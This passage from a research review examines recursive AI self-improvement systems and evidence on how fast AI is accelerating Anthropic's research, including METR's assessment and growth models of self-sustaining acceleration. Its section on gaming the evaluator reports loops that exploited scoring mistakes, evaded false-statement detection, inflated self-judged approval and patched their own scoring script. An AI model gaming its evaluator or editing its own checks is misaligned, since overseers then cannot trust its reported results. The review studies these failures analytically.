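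Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test. They had two outer agents try to improve version 47 of the inner agent. One was version 47 itself, and the other was the human-built agent that had driven the original run. Each did three runs of 50 steps. Version 47 reached an average grade of 0.780 and the human-built agent 0.782. Version 47 got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, while the human-built agent took about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to establish a difference.

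This was a harder test than comparing the system before and after self-improvement. The loop had started from a much simpler agent, so version 47 could be a far better improver than that agent and still only tie with Weco's best. The result shows no sign that AIDE² had overtaken the people who built it, but it leaves open whether the loop improved its ability to improve.

### Systems that edit their own improver or weights

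MetaRSI (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *MetaRSI / RSI2*) can write new training data, edit the harness or train the weights. A scheduling agent decides what to do next and also rewrites how each of these three procedures generates proposals. In a swap test with equal budgets and hidden data, the original improver added 4.9 points to a system, and the updated one added 7.2 points to an identical copy.

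*Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect. From the same starting agent, training the improver raised the gain it produced from 5.7 to 6.9 points, and the trained improver did better in all five repetitions. *SelfSearch* (2026) instead froze the improver as a control, which lowered the average coding score by 1.7 points with one model and 2.9 with another, although the frozen improver did slightly better in one line of descent.

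In the two swap tests, the updated improvers gained 47% and 21% more than the originals. These effects are worthwhile and hard to attribute to better starting systems. But each test covers only one comparison, so the two tests don't show whether repeated updates would keep producing better improvers.

A more capable model isn't always better at improving AI. In *RSI-Env* (2026), a model that improved itself reached 18.0% on a test of computer work. When the stronger models Sol and Astra improved it instead, it reached 13.5% and 6.7%. This may be partly because they spent less time on the task. In two other parts of the experiment, which allowed 30 hours, the model worked on itself for 25 to 29 hours, while Sol stopped after little more than one hour and Astra after four to seven. The result still weakens any argument that assumes greater capability automatically brings a greater ability to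 improve AI.

Other systems change their own weights without ordinary training. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SelfWrite, in which a model with 27 billion weights compares its internal activity on maths problems it got right and wrong, then writes a program that slightly changes its weights. Each round runs eight sessions and uses 500 hidden problems to choose which edit to keep. The edited model then writes the next edits. The gains over five rounds were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points. On a separate set of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or about seven more problems. To find out whether the edited models were better editors, researchers would need to compare this run with one in which the original model wrote every edit.

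*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain, from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen problems. Some of the gain came from reducing repetition. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. Each editing session started again from the original weights, so no improved model went on to improve itself further. The results depended heavily on model size, and a model with 9 billion weights edited itself from 47.5% down to zero.

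| System | What it changes | Evaluator | Where gains level off | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Its rules of thumb | Simulated battles, its own usefulness scores | Stalled after early wins | Keeps improvements |
| STOP | Its improvement program | Automatic scoring | No benefit with weaker models | Improves better, with GPT-4 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its harness | Coding tests | At 50.0% when its 80 rounds ended | Improves better, in coding |
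| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including training code | Automatic scoring | A 1% saving in training time | Keeps improvements |
| R-Zero | Weights | Solver's most common answer | Falls back after a few rounds | Keeps improvements |
| AIDE² | Inner agent's harness | Private scores | Last accepted change at step 85 | Keeps improvements |
| Hyperagents | Harness and improver | Benchmark scores | Still gaining during 100 rounds | Improves better |
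| MetaRSI | Data, harness, weights and improver | Hidden tests | Unclear from one swap test | Improves better |
| SelfWrite | Weights | 500 hidden problems | No gain in round five | Keeps improvements |
| Fan and colleagues' model | Weights | Practice problems | Every session starts afresh | Keeps improvements |

None of these systems provides evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, let alone a singularity. In their September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Wen and colleagues similarly conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that nobody has yet established "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". Experiments published since then make the conclusion about limited settings more convincing. To overturn their second conclusion, a loop would have to win a series of swap tests by growing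 margins. Liu and colleagues also see no AI research agent yet that turns progress on research tasks into lasting gains in both its research ability and the way it improves that ability.

### How loops game the evaluator

A loop keeps whatever scores well, including changes that exploit a mistake in the scoring. Eurisko scored each of its rules for usefulness, based on the discoveries the rule had made. One rule discovered nothing but added its own name to the credits whenever another rule made a discovery, and its score rose almost to the maximum. More than forty years later, when the Darwin Gödel Machine was given the goal of making fewer false statements, it sometimes got round the mechanism that detected them.

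Chen and colleagues collected many more cases. In a robotics study by Wang, an agent had to reach a target, and the evaluator counted any position inside a sphere around the target as a success. The agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. Its changes passed their tests for 123 rounds, but it never completed the task. In a study by Zhou, a model trained on its own judgements of its answers. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%. Judges built on other models also accepted many of the wrong answers.

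Scores can also rise without any trick, because the loop adapts to the particular tasks it practises on. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a relative of the Darwin version, went from 50.8% to 93.2% on its 60 practice tasks, a gain of 42 points. Some of that improvement carried over to two outside coding benchmarks, where it gained 10 and 13 points, less than a third of its gain on the practice tasks.

Hidden tests work well against this kind of overfitting, and they may also discourage cheating. Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE² on speeding up code for graphics chips, a kind of task the loop had never used. They measured how often an agent's code looked fast in isolation but lost its advantage in a real program. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. (*Welcome to July 15, 2026* (The Innermost Loop, 2026) reported that Weco's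 July announcement gave a fall from 63% to 34%.) Changes that only exploited the public score would have gained nothing on the private one, which may be why the rate fell.

A hidden test can still be wrong. Wang's robot agent also had to pass a held-out task, but this didn't expose the fault in the evaluator. A hidden test also becomes less reliable if researchers keep using it to choose between versions, because each choice favours whichever version was lucky on those questions. They need a final set of tasks that they haven't used to make any of these choices.

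The loop must also be unable to change the scoring. One of AIDE²'s private scoring scripts crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was sensible, but it shows that the agent's code could affect its own score, and some of the rise in the score may have come from the patch.

### What checking costs

All this checking takes a lot of computation. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured how much by giving six methods the same sequences of programming and computer tasks. The methods could learn only from tasks they had already finished. Three of them, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, tested changes on some of those tasks before adopting them. Checking accounted for 74.8%, 78.1% and 93.6%, respectively, of the tokens these methods used for self-improvement, and about 48%, 54% and 61% of all the tokens they used, including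 those for the tasks themselves.

Much of the computation was wasted. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had and only 182 million on the 89 tasks themselves. About half of Meta-Harness's self-improvement tokens went to versions that no later task used.

A much simpler method matched or beat the other three in every setting and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. After every four tasks, it revised a single page of notes based on the failures, without testing whether the new notes were better. The differences in accuracy were often tiny. On 89 computer tasks with one model, for example, the notes method got 78.7% and Meta-Harness got 77.5%, a difference of one task, but the notes method used 215 million tokens and Meta-Harness used 763 million.

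The comparison slightly disadvantages methods that use many tokens to improve themselves, because a system could keep using an improvement long after a test of about a hundred tasks. In the same setting, Meta-Harness used about 340,000 fewer tokens per task than the notes method, excluding the tokens used for self-improvement. If it had stopped improving and kept that saving, it would have needed about 1,700 tasks to offset the extra tokens it had used to improve itself. A busy company could complete that many quickly, provided the tasks stayed similar.

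Smaller gains also take more tasks to confirm. Suppose two agents each solve about half of their tasks, and researchers want the difference between them to be at least twice its typical random error. If each agent attempts its own random sample, a 10-point gain takes about 200 tasks per agent, a 5-point gain about 800 and a 1-point gain about 20,000. Using the same tasks for both agents reduces these numbers, but halving the gain still quadruples the number of tasks. A loop with shrinking gains therefore has to test each change on more and more tasks, or accept more changes that only look like improvements.

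## Measuring how much AI speeds up an AI company's research

Researchers can run a swap test because they can give two improvers identical copies of a system. Nobody can do this with a whole company, for example by running Anthropic for a year with its Claude models and then again without them, so estimates of how much AI speeds up a company's research use less direct evidence. This evidence consists of, roughly from weakest to strongest, the share of code that AI writes, staff estimates of their own productivity, tests of research skill, controlled trials, and the speed at which the company's models improve.

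These don't all measure the same quantity. "Uplift" here means the factor by which AI assistance multiplies what researchers get done in a given time. An uplift of 3 wouldn't make a company's models improve three times as fast, because progress also depends on chips for experiments and training.

### How much code AI writes

According to a June report in Tom's Hardware, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software. By September the figure was over 90%, as Infobae reported in October from the company's securities filing. These figures are weak evidence of a speedup. If an engineer who used to type 100 lines of code a day now describes the same lines to Claude and checks the result, the AI-written share of their code rises from 0% to 100%, but they may save very little time. The measure also can't rise much further.

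The amount of code per person is more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Infobae puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold increase could mean for research. (Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.) He uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

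$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $q_n$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of other work, such as thinking and writing, and $\beta$ is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor of $M$ and the amount of other work stays the same, the uplift is $M^\beta$. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, so an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$.

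The answer could depend on how easily extra code makes up for a lack of other work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In the Cobb-Douglas function, $\sigma$ is 1. Kwa tries other values and finds that they hardly matter, but this is a coincidence that happens when $M$ is close to $e^2 \approx 7.4$. It no longer holds when his formulas are applied to the third-quarter figure:

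| Elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ | Uplift with 8 times the code | Uplift with 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The bottom and top values in the last column are hard to believe, because they would mean that staff now spend about 4% or 96% of their time coding. Even a value in the middle depends on all the new lines of code being as useful as the old ones.

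The eightfold increase in Anthropic's lines of code probably overstates the increase in work done. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as it used to be, the eightfold increase is 4.4-fold after adjusting for wordiness. Kwa combines this with a model in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and gets an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to make things they would never have bothered to make by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa's best guess for uplift from coding agents alone was about 2.5 in the second quarter.

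Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work Claude leads, which is closer to what people mean by automated research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. If that 26% took people no time and nothing else had changed, staff could do $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times as much work. The true uplift could be much higher, since Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

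### What staff say about their own uplift

In March 2026, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate that AI had raised their output to 4 times its normal level. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as well off without its AI if every technical employee instead got four hours' work done per hour, including in meetings. The post considers an uplift that large very unlikely.

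Survey answers depend a lot on how the question is worded. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI tools, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median reported increase in the *value* of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. She worked ten times as fast, but if she would have given up at most two hours of other work for the dashboard, that hour was at most twice as valuable as an ordinary one.

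Respondents put the value of their work at 1.3 times normal for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Surveys that keep the same wording could still show a trend if everyone exaggerates, as long as the exaggeration stays constant. But these respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory.

METR (2026) criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

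METR's 2025 trial gives the best reason to doubt staff estimates. Developers in the trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5. By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x. Correcting for an error of the same size would still leave an uplift of about 8x, but nobody knows whether the error stays the same size when people hand over whole projects to AI.

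### Tests of research skill

A company can instead test its models on tasks that resemble its own research. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

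OpenAI has a self-improvement index, on which the score rose from 41.7% to 57.9% across two models.

These are all large gains in skill, and they are better evidence than opinions because every model can be tested with the same budget and scoring. But none can be converted directly into uplift. Engineers have already optimised the code that a company uses for its real training runs, so there may be little left to gain there. The value of going from 42% to 58% on an index depends on how much of the company's research resembles the test, and on how often projects get stuck on the parts that don't.

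Existing tests are also becoming less useful for measuring progress. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in its own assessment in August because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues also describe research-relevant abilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### Trials with and without AI

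Of these methods, only a controlled trial isolates the effect of AI. For its first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, METR recruited experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which of their programming issues they could use AI for. The developers took about 20% longer on the issues where AI was allowed.

That result is out of date because the tools were from the era of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. It remains useful mainly as a warning about self-reports. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when METR tried again in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. And it was hard to tell how long a task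 took when a developer had several agents working on different tasks at once.

The refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose half of 100 developers work 3 times as fast with AI and the other half 1.2 times as fast, for an average of 2.1. If 40 of the first group refuse to take part, the average among the remaining 60 is only 1.5. This problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful. METR concluded that the new data gave an unreliable signal and began redesigning the experiment.

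A possible replacement is to estimate from usage records how long AI-assisted work would have taken a person. In a pilot with METR, Anthropic shared aggregated data about how people use Claude, and Claude's time estimates correlated with the time developers took. But estimates can correlate perfectly with real times and still be wrong. If every estimate were three times too long, the calculated uplift would be three times too high. METR is still working out whether the method can measure the speed of research.

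Even a perfect trial would measure only how quickly people finish the tasks they are given. A company that finishes its experiments twice as fast may still be running the wrong ones or waiting for chips.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct approach is to measure the research's output by checking whether the company's models are improving faster than before. This comparison is the main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5.

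Anthropic invited METR in, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models was still restricted.

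The measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR fitted one slope to Anthropic's models from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to its models since then. The second slope is 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. METR's overall judgement is that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as before, but it allows for a wider range than the confidence interval and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

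In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares METR's figure of 1.9 with an estimate of about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document, and attributes the increase to the recent unreleased internal models.

Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Including models from all developers lowers the figure from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this gap. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's older models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep and be a reason to trust 1.9 less. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

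The ratio also depends on the index's scale, which is least reliable at the top, where Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. According to METR, AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported early signs that it soon might.

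Most of the reasons for the 80% are secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help competitors move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the removal means outsiders can examine the slope but not the explanation for it. METR also says the hidden evidence often had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

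Bot Mutiny lists other problems with the process. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. METR depends on the goodwill of the company it is assessing, though none of these problems suggests that the 1.9 figure is wrong.

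### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

It matters whether the true figure is above 2 because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version of the policy that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

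Anthropic's statements have put it steadily closer to that threshold. In April it described its progress as "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. Its August Risk Report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Shortly before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

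Anthropic's public August statement was more definite than its private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right, since the public version didn't show how close the estimate was to 2.

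METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thinks it is plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, reads it as showing that Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold. Whether it has depends on how strictly one reads the policy. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. That is less than a doubling, but the policy, as Cotra summarises it, requires only that a doubling be *plausibly* attributable to AI. The baseline is also debatable, because it runs until October 2025, when AI was already helping somewhat, and METR says it could have overestimated the acceleration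 if the historical rate was unusually slow.

With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Anthropic could be above or below the threshold of 2. Because the threshold is supposed to give early warning, being this close is reason enough to act as if Anthropic had crossed it.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, about tenfold. She reaches that estimate in four steps, each with its own assumption.

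1. *AI is responsible for the doubling.* Cotra starts from capabilities improving twice as fast because of AI, which rounds METR's estimates up slightly.
2. *Better algorithms did all the extra work.* Capabilities grow through more training compute and through algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If training compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to make up the whole difference. Cotra estimates that it must grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
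3. *Labor and experiments matter equally.* Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and chips for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function that gives the two equal weight, so progress depends on the square root of labor. To go 2 to 3 times as fast with the same experimental compute, the company needs the square of that in labor, or 4 to 9 times as much.
4. *Ideas get harder to find.* A company that makes progress faster also uses up the easy ideas faster. If the remaining ones take 30% more labor, for example, an uplift of 8 has to become more than 10 just to keep up the same pace. Cotra settles on about 10 and calls it very uncertain.

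Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is usually a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She notes that the result is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, but informal self-reports are too unreliable to add much support.

The first three steps fit into one formula. Let $a$ be the factor by which AI speeds up capability progress, $s$ the share of earlier progress that came from algorithmic efficiency, and $\lambda$ the elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to labor, meaning the percentage by which progress speeds up when labor increases by 1%. The uplift needed is

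$$\left(1 + \frac{a-1}{s}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 in the second step corresponds to $s$ between a half and two thirds. With $a = 2$, $s = 0.55$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the formula gives 7.9. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Changed assumption | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9 |
| AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold pace ($a = 1.72$) | 5.3 |
| AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold pace ($a = 1.32$) | 2.5 |
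| Half of earlier progress came from efficiency ($s = 0.5$) | 9.0 |
| Two thirds of it did ($s = 0.67$) | 6.2 |
| Labor counts for more ($\lambda = 0.7$) | 4.4 |
| Labor counts for less ($\lambda = 0.33$) | 23 |

The most important assumption about how research works is that labor and experiments have equal weight. This weighting is used as an exponent, and no one has published a measurement of it. A doubling of progress would imply an enormous uplift if experiments are the main constraint, but an uplift of only 4 or 5 if clever researchers can get by with few experiments. The doubling itself matters about as much, but METR has at least measured that.

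Under the same formula, Kwa's estimated uplift of 2.5 would make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and capabilities only 1.3 times as fast, well short of 1.7. Anthropic's staff were also writing 2.5 times as much code as before in late 2025, earlier in the period that METR studied, compared with 8 times as much by the second quarter. So either the uplift was much larger than the amount of code suggests, or labor matters more than Cotra assumes, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. The jump to 45 times as much code in the third quarter could fit an uplift of 10 this autumn, but it can't explain faster progress last winter.

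### Other explanations for the acceleration

The most persuasive alternative explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a technique that had already sped up OpenAI. In a comment on METR's assessment, posted in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in pace in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI likewise found that reasoning models seemed to be driving the acceleration in its data. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's models show no such speedup in 2024 but show one of about the same size in late 2025.

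According to nostalgebraist, each of the two companies sped up once, at different times. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as in early 2024, and nostalgebraist says they aren't. Separate speedups would also help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, because the baseline then already includes OpenAI's faster pace.

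METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors contributed to the speedup in late 2025. It claims that AI is the main reason progress is *still* fast. But OpenAI's progress also stayed fast after 2024, so a lasting change of pace isn't by itself evidence of AI assistance. METR's redacted evidence may address this objection, but outsiders can't check. If a new training method caused the speedup, the trend line should be steeper but roughly straight, whereas growing AI assistance should make the line keep getting steeper.

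The recent data covers a single year and few models, so it is hard to tell a one-time jump from an acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and suspects that Mythos, a new and larger class of model, brought a one-time jump. METR rules out a jump with no change in pace, but dprkay finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. A company can't repeat such a jump by doing more research, only by building another much larger model.

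Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but disputes AI's share of it. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but companies also need compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can test more ideas, so it pays the company to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which algorithmic progress is proportional to

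$$(\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

Suppose AI triples labor and the company triples its R&D compute to match. Labor alone would make progress $3^{0.55} \approx 1.8$ times as fast, compute alone $3^{0.45} \approx 1.6$ times, and both together 3 times. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. The argument assumes that Anthropic did what it had an incentive to do, so it would fail if the company's experimental compute grew no faster than before.

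If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them worth buying, then AI also deserves some indirect credit for what the chips contributed. This may not matter much for Anthropic's threshold, but it matters for whether the loop can keep accelerating without outside help. AI can write more code without a new data centre, but it can't run more experiments without one.

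## Working out whether the acceleration would sustain itself

Economists model how research effort turns into better algorithms to work out whether AI's help alone could keep progress speeding up. In the model, AI supplies the research effort and the number of chips stays fixed.

### A growth model in which AI does the research

The usual starting point is a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology. Ord writes it as

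$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

- $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, and $\dot{A}$ is the amount it grows per unit of time.
- $L$ is the amount of research labor.
- $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher, which sets the overall pace.
- $\lambda$ measures how well research divides among more people. At 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. It is usually lower, because people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
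- $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At 0, a team of fixed size would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. The higher $\beta$ is, the faster that percentage falls as efficiency rises.

Growth slows if the number of human researchers is fixed and $\beta$ is above 0. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially only because the number of researchers has too.

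AI changes this by making labor depend on efficiency. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, $C$. If $A$ measures how much work each unit of computing power can do, then $L = C \cdot A$, and doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. Putting this into the formula gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling of $A$ now multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by $2^{\beta}$, because easy ideas are scarcer. Growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is bigger than $\beta$, which makes the exponent on $A$ bigger than 1.

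With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the exponent is 0.7 and the growth rate falls by 19% with every doubling. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the exponent is 1.4 and the growth rate rises by 32%. If the first doubling takes six months in both cases, the later ones take:

| Doubling of $A$ | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 7.4 | 4.5 |
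| 3rd | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| 4th | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| 5th | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| 10th | 39.0 | 0.5 |

Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, take 15 years with the lower exponent and 23 months with the higher one. With the higher exponent, $A$ becomes infinite in the formula after about 25 months.

Growth can be very fast even while it is slowing, because replacing people with AI could greatly increase the amount of labor at the start. GovAI estimates that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses around half a million tokens on a research task lasting up to eight hours. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models.

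If AI multiplied a company's research labor by a thousand, and efficiency had been doubling every six months, progress would start out 32 times as fast, even with the lower exponent. It would then slow down, returning to the old pace after about two years, but by then efficiency would have risen 100,000-fold. This calculation takes the formula far beyond the range where it has been tested. The first doubling would take six days, much less time than a large training run, and GovAI notes that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year. Still, the example is a good reason not to assume that an acceleration would have no dramatic effect just because it fades.

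The step from efficiency to labor is also uncertain. It requires a measure of how efficiently a company can *run* AI, but the available estimates measure how efficiently it can *train* AI. Better training methods produce a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a gain in capability is worth. It could be worth more than the formula assumes, since a million mediocre researchers may not replace one brilliant one. Ord says that the model describes an "efficiency explosion", and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion.

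### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that AI labor rises in step with efficiency. They break the feedback into three elasticities, each giving the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if their product is greater than 1:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on effort} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1$$

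- The *return to research* is the long-run growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort. In Jones's formula it equals $\lambda/\beta$.
- The *effect of capability on effort* is how much research effort rises when models become more capable. Effort here combines people, AI researchers and experiments.
- The *effect of efficiency on capability* is how much more capable models become when algorithms become more efficient.

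The elasticities multiply because they form a loop. Better algorithms make better models, better models add research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. Progress slows as ideas get harder to find, and the product of the elasticities is the share of that slowdown that AI's help offsets. If the company stopped adding chips and people, progress would still slow at a product of 0.6, hold steady at 1, and speed up above 1.

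Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. In Epoch's data, doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 index points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. A 1% gain in efficiency then adds 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made research about 15% more productive.

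They estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, which is 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. The product is therefore about 0.6, too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

That conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high. It also covers only people's own work, while the condition concerns all research effort. If people's work makes up half of that effort, for example, a fourfold uplift only doubles the total, which is 4% per point. But the tripling of algorithmic efficiency is one of the lower estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year, which covers every stage of building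 a model. With that estimate and the same growth in research inputs, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose uplift rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first 12 points, then to 4 over the last four. The overall average would still be 9% per point, but the average for the last four would be 28%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of capability on effort is rising, so an average since early 2025 probably understates the current effect.

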